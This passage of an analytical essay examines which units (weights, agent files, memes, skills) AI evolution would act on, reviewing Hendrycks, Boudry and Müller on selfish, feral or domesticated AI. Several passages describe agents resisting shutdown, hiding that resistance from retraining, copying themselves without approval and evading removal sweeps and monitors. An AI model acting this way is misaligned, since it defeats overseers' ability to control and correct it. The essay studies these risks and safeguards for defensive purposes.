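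Rainey's colleagues Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell built such a scaffold in the laboratory. They filled sixty small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria, a mixture that looks yellow. Every 48 hours they chose thirty wells, used samples of about a hundred cells from each to start two new wells, and discarded the other thirty. The green bacteria grow faster, and they had taken over completely by the end of 35 rounds when the researchers chose wells at random. Choosing the yellowest wells preserved the mixture.

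No cell was yellow, and the researchers did not copy any well exactly. A new well resembled its parent only because its founding cells came from there, yet selection among wells still outweighed selection among cells. Rainey predicts that, with more time, the bacteria would evolve ways to keep the balance themselves, and nobody would need to choose the wells anymore. Mathematical models support this prediction, but the experiment did not show it.

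### Humans and their AI devices

Rainey proposes a law as the scaffold for humans and AI. It would require everyone to own an AI device that learns from its owner, and parents to pass its contents on to their children's devices. The AI would not need to enter human DNA. People already do something similar when they hand down an old phone with its apps and accounts. Unlike a hammer, which can also be handed down, an AI device responds to its owner and could affect whom people marry, how healthy they are and what they believe. If some pairings of person and device led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the pair.

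In this scenario, parents reproduce by having a child and copying the device's contents for it. The child inherits genes and algorithms shaped by the parents' use. Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable" in 2023. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, about a later paper by Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg, describes the idea as still speculative.

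The more cautious description seems right, partly because of a condition that Rainey himself sets for gut microbes. He writes that a person and their microbes would evolve as one unit if babies received all their microbes from their mothers and no others arrived later. Software updates are like microbes that arrive later. If updates replace 5 per cent of an assistant's inherited contents each year, 28 per cent is left after 25 years, when the child who inherited it might have children. If they replace 30 per cent a year, less than a thousandth is left. An update that goes to every customer also makes different families' assistants more alike.

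A study could therefore refute the proposal for a given kind of device by comparing assistants a generation after the transfer. If a grown child's assistant resembled the parents' no more than it resembled a stranger's, the pair would have no joint inheritance beyond the child's genes. Nor would there be selection on the pair if differences between assistants had no effect on how many children people raised.

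In his 2026 paper, Rainey asks what happens when the new partner comes from inside a lineage instead of from outside. He calls the result an autogenic transition if the partner becomes part of what parents pass on to offspring. Most things that organisms produce never make this transition. Language and tools, for example, changed human evolution without forming a new individual with us. Tumour cells from dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish have instead become separate lineages, known as transmissible cancers, that spread from animal to animal and harm their hosts. These cancers are the best evidence that an organism's own products can start a new evolving population, though they do not show that such a population will join its host.

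Rainey describes three routes for AI:

| Route | How the AI lasts | Would human and AI reproduce as a unit? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared systems that shape people's lives | Developers retrain and update them | No, although they change which people do well |
| AI lineages that replicate independently | They leave varied descendants of their own | Possibly, if their reproduction became tied to that of humans |
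| AI that parents pass to children | Each family copies its own version | Yes, if the copying were reliable |

Today's language models fit the first route best. Only the third is a clear case of an autogenic transition.

Businesses might become units of selection sooner than families. Rainey notes that companies vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a company stored its routines, training material and ways of making decisions in an AI system that someone could install elsewhere. The system would recruit new staff and run a new company much like the old one. Franchises already come close, since each restaurant in a chain works from the same manual. Setting up a new company takes months, while a human generation takes decades, so selection would have many more generations to act on. But to show that the whole company was the unit, researchers would have to find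 that descendants resembled their parent more than they resembled unrelated companies using the same AI product.

If humans and AI became one individual, humans might not be in charge. Complex cells formed from two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the position of the mitochondrion, and that having created the AI would not protect them. Selection could produce this outcome, but we can't estimate how likely it is from one ancient merger.

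### Several units at once

Parts, designs and companies could all evolve at the same time as weights and prompts, a view called pluralism. Müller and colleagues' definition of evolvable AI already implies this view, since it lists components, learning rules and deployment conditions together. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, likewise want risk assessments to examine both the model and the whole agentic system around it.

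Pluralism can become too broad. The philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray suggested that, on a broad definition, anything an organism reliably rebuilds in each generation is a replicator. Godfrey-Smith replies that the term would then cover thumbs, stomachs and leaves, and would no longer pick out anything useful. The blog post *Substrates of Selection* similarly argues that the mechanisms behind genes, memes and everything else that persists differ so much that a theory covering them all may have almost no interesting implications.

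When a chatbot becomes more flattering, a pluralist can say that the weights evolved, or the prompt, or the design. The pluralist could say the same if it became less flattering, so this explains neither change. Researchers could learn more by swapping the old and new parts. Suppose the old weights with the old prompt score 40 for flattery, and the new weights with the new prompt score 57. If the new weights with the old prompt score 42, and the old weights with the new prompt score 55, most of the change comes from the prompt. If each new part alone added only 2 points, most of the change would depend on the combination, and a descendant would inherit it only if both parts were copied together. Researchers could then use records of who copied what to determine whether selection contributed to the change.

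Pluralism is most useful when selection at one level opposes selection at another, as it can between genes and organisms. Some house mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to about 90 per cent of his offspring instead of the usual half, because it disables sperm that lack it. In many forms of the t haplotype, embryos with two copies die. If mice mate at random and a single copy does no other harm, the haplotype spreads until two thirds of adults carry it and a fifth of all embryos die in every generation. Wild mice carry it less often than this, for reasons biologists still debate. Explaining why the haplotype neither disappears nor spreads to every mouse requires considering both its harm to the mice and its advantage among sperm.

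Organisms have ways of limiting such conflicts. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mother, and Rainey points out that inheriting them from both parents would probably cause conflicts that harm the offspring. He suggests that it may also matter whether a child's AI comes from one parent or both. Organisms never control these conflicts completely, and a cell that escapes the body's limits on division can still grow into a tumour.

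A skill for AI agents could behave like the t haplotype if it led agents to recommend it to others while making them worse at their work. Suppose that 100 agents have the skill, that every ten of them get three more agents to install it each month, and that owners then shut down 20 per cent of the agents that have it. The number of agents with the skill rises to 130 and falls to 104 in the first month, and reaches about 160 after a year, even though owners shut down agents without the skill much less often. If owners shut down 30 per cent instead, only about 32 are left after a year. Predicting whether such a skill will spread therefore requires measuring both how fast it passes between agents and how fast owners remove the agents that carry it.

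## How the choice of unit changes the risk

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that evolution will make AI dangerous, but it does not specify a single copied unit. It argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and resist shutdown. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, so an agent can be selfish without intending anything. Whether his conclusion follows depends a good deal on which information is being spread.

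### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has two premises. The first is that competition weakens safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made males spare those cubs would not last long. If both premises hold, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

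Hendrycks imagines one company telling its agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would help. Its owner gains on rivals, and they copy the agent's design, though no company set out to build a criminal AI. As months pass without a mistake, companies also cut back on human checks to save money.

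He uses Lewontin's three conditions but calls inheritance "retention", and he sets a low bar for it. Any similarity between one version and the next is enough, with or without reproduction. In support he cites the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is an agent's score for some trait, *w* is the number of successors it has, and a bar marks an average. The first term is selection, which is positive if agents with high scores have more successors. The second term is the average difference in score between successors and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of successors.

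Suppose a population of agents averages 20 on a 100-point scale of resistance to shutdown. Resistant agents have more successors, which by itself would raise the average by 6. But developers retrain every successor, which lowers its score by 8. The next generation averages 18, so resistance declines even though selection favours it. Now suppose the retraining mostly teaches successors to hide their resistance, lowering the true score by only 2 but the measured score by 8. The developers then measure an average of 18 when the true average is 24.

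Both outcomes fit the equation, so we can't predict which way a trait will move just from knowing that Lewontin's conditions are met. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, but he expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, differ widely and face fierce competition.

### Customised versions, designed successors and imitation

Hendrycks names three ways AI agents could retain traits: people customise earlier versions, agents design similar but better agents, or agents imitate earlier ones. A different unit is copied in each case.

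People customise an agent by copying its weights and fine-tuning them, or by copying its text files and editing them. Inheritance is strong in both cases. It is less clear that selfish behaviour gets the weights copied. Hendrycks points out that an agent closely integrated into a company's operations is harder to switch off. But switching off a running agent leaves its weights file in place, and resisting shutdown does not create another copy.

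Suppose 10,000 firms try a model that is easy to remove, and half still use it a year later. A second model is hard to remove, so 95 per cent of the firms that try it keep it, but only 2,000 try it because others hear about the problem first. The first model ends the year with 5,000 installations and the second with 1,900. If firms discovered the problem only after installing the second model, it would end the year with more installations than the first. For weights, Hendrycks's conclusion depends on what buyers can find out in advance.

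The conclusion follows more directly for agent files. An agent that copies its workspace to a new server without asking has made another copy through its own behaviour, and no buyer had to approve it. If its files contain instructions to do this, the copy will tend to do it too.

When an AI designs its successor, what counts as "selfish" depends on the unit being copied. Suppose a company asks its current model to design a replacement with new weights. If the unit is the weights, helping is self-sacrifice, because the company will retire the old file, and the selfish choice would be to sabotage the project. If the unit is a tendency that the successor could share, such as overconfidence, the selfish choice is to build that tendency into the new model. Hendrycks's conclusion requires a tendency of this kind, and it also requires successors to resemble their own designer more than they resemble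 other models.

He also counts it as retention when developers train a model from scratch but reuse successful datasets, architectures and training environments. These can carry a trait forward, but if every company uses the same dataset, the dataset cannot explain why one company's models leave more successors than another's.

When agents imitate each other, they copy behaviour, so the copied unit is a meme. A meme can spread even when it harms its carriers, as beliefs about witches did. For example, an agent that spends its budget reposting a slogan helps the slogan spread but may lose its owner's support. Selection favours behaviours that other agents imitate, which could include helpful habits such as citing sources. Imitation gives good reason to expect catchy behaviour, but much less reason to expect agents that look after themselves.

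### Domesticated AI

A replicator can be "selfish" in Dawkins's metaphorical sense while the animal carrying it is gentle. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) gives the example of cocker spaniels. Saying that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears and soft fur isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing to the fact that people like cute dogs.

Their main objection is that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover any process in which some variants leave more descendants, including selective breeding. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where nobody chooses. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

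In biology, the usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI thoroughly domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. An animal or an AI "goes feral" when it escapes human control over its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if AI systems went feral and competed for many generations.

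Domesticated AI systems will tend to have the traits their breeders want, which does not necessarily make them safe. An army could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with organisms using a framework from Godfrey-Smith, in which a population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. In their comparison, AI development is less Darwinian than most biological evolution because developers borrow freely from unrelated systems, make large changes at once and can foresee some of the results. This is persuasive for flagship models, but agent files belong elsewhere in the framework because their changes are often small and frequent, and an agent can make them while nobody is watching.

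Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could override what breeders want. They point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures exposed after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but as a success for regulation. Deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent in 20 years, though he warns that many of the rules followed fatal accidents. Aviation seems better evidence for competition under strict rules than for competition alone. Airline passengers also bear the risk of a crash themselves, whereas an AI agent may harm people who never chose to use it.

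An AI might also work out what its selectors want and hide its selfishness, which is a harder problem. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which makes the argument circular. This is a good answer to the claim that deception explains where selfishness comes from, but a weaker one if training sometimes produces a slight selfish tendency by accident and testing then favours models that conceal it.

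They add that a Darwinian account would need the trait to build up over many generations without the designers responding effectively. Whether the designers respond could depend on how they test. Suppose a trait rises by 2 points a generation, and the designers investigate any version that differs from its predecessor by 5 points or more. They would never investigate, even though the trait would rise by 20 points over ten generations. If they compared each version with the original, they would investigate in the third generation, when the total rise reached 6 points.

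### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that distinguished breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. This is close to the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Boudry responded in a letter to the journal, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, and in a longer essay, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). Müller and colleagues replied in July.

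Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that self-replicating agents should probably be banned and that some AI will plausibly go feral one day, but he denies that current methods are bringing this close.

Müller and colleagues' strongest argument is that breeding AI could itself weaken people's control over it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. The NESS (2026), a science blog, notes that nobody has yet bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans.

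Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. They show that ability in one field need not bring a desire for power, but a chess program cannot use its skill to open a bank account or break into a server. General-purpose agents are getting better at writing code and operating computers, skills they would need to copy themselves. Their ability to escape can therefore grow even if they have no desire to escape.

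The two sides also disagree about what happens when thousands of people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues think that openly released weights and agent templates look more like ecology than husbandry, since anyone can easily copy and modify them. Boudry replies that most domestication happened this way. Countless farmers and dog owners followed their own tastes, so they bred for many different traits. He thinks such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

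Both could be right, because variety makes it less likely that all AI goes wrong in the same way, but a single agent is enough to start a feral population. Suppose 10,000 people each breed their own agents, and each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of releasing one that copies itself without supervision. The chance that at least one of them does so is 86 per cent, even though nearly all the agents remain tame.

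Another disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right about the benchmarks, but people who set a criterion do not necessarily control each copy, because they can leave the system to apply the criterion thousands of times without looking at what it produces.

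If a population does go feral, attempts to remove it may favour whatever is hardest to remove, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This can happen with agent files, which can acquire heritable changes that hide them, but not with exact copies of a weights file. Suppose a million unwanted copies are running, none of them reproduce for now, and each sweep removes 95 per cent of the copies that defenders can detect. If the copies are identical, 50,000 are left after one sweep, 2,500 after two and 125 after three. If one copy in a thousand has a heritable change that hides it completely, about 1,125 copies are left after three sweeps, and 89 per cent of them are hidden.

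Boudry accepts the warning but expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses. He argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral AI. He admits one exception, which is that human hunters wiped out many large animals. Müller and colleagues are less reassured, because AI and people use some of the same resources. They also point out that an organism can manipulate another without being cleverer, as the rabies virus does with mammals.

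The reply in July rests largely on the precautionary principle. Müller and colleagues quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and call for action based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. The original principle is enough to justify measures that impose little burden, such as requiring permission before an agent sets up another agent. The stronger version could justify banning nearly all fine-tuning, however burdensome the ban, if a single expert thought fine-tuning might lead to catastrophe.

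The reply argues that the threat is near, citing tests in which models copied themselves to other machines. The tests show that models have a necessary skill, but exact copies of the weights cannot adapt. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the copying did not result from evolution. But they argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible, and that deception could help by giving AI systems influence over people.

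Müller and colleagues also defend their phrase "Wuhan moment". Boudry had objected that the virus behind Covid-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in wild animals, while AI has always been domesticated. They reply that they meant that scientists knew how new animal viruses could reach people, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes in advance.

Biology gives some support to each side. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, says domestication is not always one-way, although it can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature. A commenter on Boudry's essay writes that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite.

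How long AI would stay tame depends on which unit is copied. Exact copies of the weights keep their safety training indefinitely, although fine-tuning can remove it. An agent copied as files loses the effects of safety training immediately if the files move to a model that never had it.

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides look at different units. Boudry's best evidence concerns flagship models, which companies train, test and replace. Müller and colleagues' best evidence concerns open weights and agent templates, which anyone can alter and pass on. One can consistently think that flagship weights are domesticated and that some agent files are close to going feral. The two sides would still disagree about whether greater ability weakens breeders' control, and how much evidence of danger regulators should require before they act.

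Open Forum takes a middle position on the claim that AI may be starting a major transition in evolution. It argues that modern AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution, but that growing complexity and new forms of teamwork are not yet evidence of a major transition because they also occur in ordinary evolution.

### Thresholds for evolvability

The distinction between breeders and ecosystems is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which one a system belongs to. Rana and Singh therefore propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

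1. The system can replicate or create new instances by itself.
2. Prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a heritable form.
3. Something produces variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
4. Something selects, such as benchmarks, market success, user engagement or the evasion of controls.
5. The system can act on its environment through browsers, command lines, cloud services or robots.

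They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merged models and deployment settings. Such records would make it possible to measure heritability and to find every descendant of a faulty file. The requirements for release would include that an agent cannot acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, that each variant carries a signature its developer can revoke, and that the agent passes shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions.

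Testing the whole agent would be a clear improvement on testing the weights alone. In a recent system called Continual Harness, the agent can revise its own prompt, memory, skills and helper agents while it runs. It might therefore differ from the agent that was safety-tested a week earlier, even if the weights have not changed.

The five properties are less useful as thresholds, because many ordinary agents would have all of them. An OpenClaw agent can set up a copy of itself, keeps its notes in files, edits those files, survives if its owner likes it, and uses a command line. Alice's BobClaw would probably have all five properties, and few people would think it as dangerous as a worm.

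Measuring how many copies arise without anyone's approval would help. Suppose one company sets up 1,000 agents and approves every one, while another deployment has only three agents, each of which makes an average of 1.2 unapproved copies before somebody removes it. The first population grows only when the company decides it should. If nothing else changes, the second will have about 27,000 agents in its fiftieth generation. A regulator who ranked deployments by their current number of agents would start with the first, even though the second is the one growing without approval.

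### After model A shuts down

A design studio runs an agent called Wren on model A, which it rents from an AI company. Wren's files include an instruction to end its messages with "Small steps, no secrets", and customers have started posting the phrase online. The company then shuts model A down and deletes the weights. The studio changes one line in Wren's settings to switch it to model B and keeps the same files. Customers keep posting the phrase. Whether Wren's lineage has ended depends on whether the unit is the weights, the files or the phrase.

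| Copied unit | After the shutdown | What would end the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's weights | Ended, if no copy is left anywhere | The deletion has already done so |
| Models trained from A or on its output | Continue | Withdrawing each of them and stopping further training from them |
| Wren's files | Continue on model B | Deleting the workspace and every backup |
| The phrase | Continues among customers | People losing interest, or the removal of every post and prompt containing it |
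| A booking skill that Wren shared | Continues in other agents | Removing it from the registry and from each agent |

If a company archives a model's weights instead of deleting them, the model's lineage is dormant, like seeds in cold storage. It resumes if the company runs the model again, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Wren's files and the phrase had a common origin but can now evolve separately. The studio could check this by changing the phrase in the files to "Small steps, open books". If new posts use the new wording, customers are still copying it from Wren, but if the posts keep the old wording, customers are copying each other. If model B produces the old phrase for people who have never seen it, the phrase may come from that model's training.

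The answer matters if Wren was doing harm. Suppose it had been telling customers that their payments had gone through when some had failed. The studio could find the cause by swapping models and files, as with the flattering chatbot. If most of the harm comes from the files, perhaps a line such as "keep customers calm", shutting down model A will barely reduce it. But the studio has to run the test before the company deletes model A.

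### A comparison of risks and safeguards

In the table below, (E) marks a cell that rests mainly on measurements or documented practice, and (J) marks one that rests mainly on judgement. Researchers have observed what an (E) cell describes somewhere, often in a laboratory, but it isn't necessarily common.

| | Weights | Trained descendants | Agent files | Memes | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
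| **Cost of a copy** | 16 minutes to send 119 gigabytes, then two H100s to run it (E) | 100 to 200 dollars to distil one very small model (E) | Under a second to send 50 kilobytes, plus a server and access to a model (E) | A post or a message (J) | Usually one small download (J) |
| **Source of variation** | None in exact copies (E) | New training data and merging (E) | Edits by owners and agents (E) | Rewording by people and models (E) | Edits and new combinations (E) |
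| **Generation time** | About an hour in one laboratory chain (E) | Two days for one small model (E) | Probably minutes (J) | Seconds between agents, days between people (J) | Days to months (J) |
| **Who selects** | Developers and downloaders; for escaped copies, defenders and the supply of hardware (J) | Developers, then people who build on published models (E) | Owners, and possibly hosting and AI companies (J) | Readers, other agents and website rankings (J) | Developers and users who install them (E) |
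| **Plausible worst harm** | A capable model carries out attacks beyond anyone's control (J) | A hidden fault spreads through a popular model family (J) | Agents run scams, send spam and take over computers (J) | Some users suffer severe psychological harm (J) | One malicious skill compromises thousands of agents (J) |
| **Main safeguard** | Weight security (J) | Control of training and release (J) | Monitoring by hosts and AI companies (J) | Filtering of training data and messages (J) | Vetting of shared components (J) |

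The evidence is strongest for how each unit is copied and how it varies. The table's entries on worst harm are all judgements. The matches between units and safeguards are too, because nobody has tried these safeguards against an evolving population of AI systems. Memes and agent files are easy to copy, but they are not necessarily the greatest risk, because a stolen weights file carries far more of an agent's abilities.

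No single safeguard works for every unit in the table. Müller and colleagues want central control over AI reproduction to be absolute and complete. That may be conceivable for the weights of a few flagship models, which require large computers and sit on a small number of servers, but it is not realistic for a paragraph of text that a person can retype.

### Mistakes that each choice invites

Even if a company guards its weights perfectly, agent files may leave in an ordinary email. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents spreading this way will rely on leading commercial models at first, which gives AI companies a chance to notice them. The model reads the agent's SOUL.md file in every session, so its supplier could look for the same unusual text arriving from many accounts.

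Such monitoring would produce many false alarms, because harmless agents also share templates. Suppose 20 of 40,000 agents are unauthorised copies, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 419 agents, of which only 19 are unauthorised, so the company would need to look for further signs before cutting anyone off. The detector also can't catch an agent that runs its own model, so the hosting company or the owner of the hardware would have to notice it.

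Withdrawing a faulty model does not remove the fault from models already trained from it. Deleting IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, would not change any of its descendants. It would also be a mistake to reject the whole family, because later training may have removed the fault from some branches, and others may have split off before it arose. Lineage records would show which models to test first.

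People who focus on agent files can forget to repeat their safety tests when the files move to another model. Deleting the files may also fail to remove a persona if the model tends to produce it from almost any prompt. Counting copies exaggerates the danger when owners made all of them on purpose.

Vetting parts one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. A skill that reads private email and a skill that posts to a public website may each be safe, but an agent with both can publish private messages. A registry with 1,000 skills has 499,500 possible pairs, too many for people to check by hand. Software can instead check what an agent is about to do with its skills. Zhang and colleagues found that filtering at that stage worked well against dormant instructions, but that the supply of shared skills remained vulnerable with every model they tested.

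Not every viral phrase is a sign of an evolving AI, and assuming otherwise is the most common mistake with memes. In early 2026 OpenClaw agents filled Moltbook, a discussion site built for them, with manifestos and stories. *Agents Unleashed* reports that their owners' prompts, or just the descriptions in their default memory files, had led them to write these. Similar files could therefore produce a thousand similar manifestos without any agent having copied another. Before calling this evolution, researchers would have to check whether agents pick up differences from the posts they read and pass them on.

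A company that filters its training data by removing every page containing a harmful persona's favourite phrases may also remove articles that warn people about the persona. The filter may still miss the persona's traits, since a trait such as a preference for owls can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers. The company would have to test the trained model's behaviour as well as search the data for those phrases.
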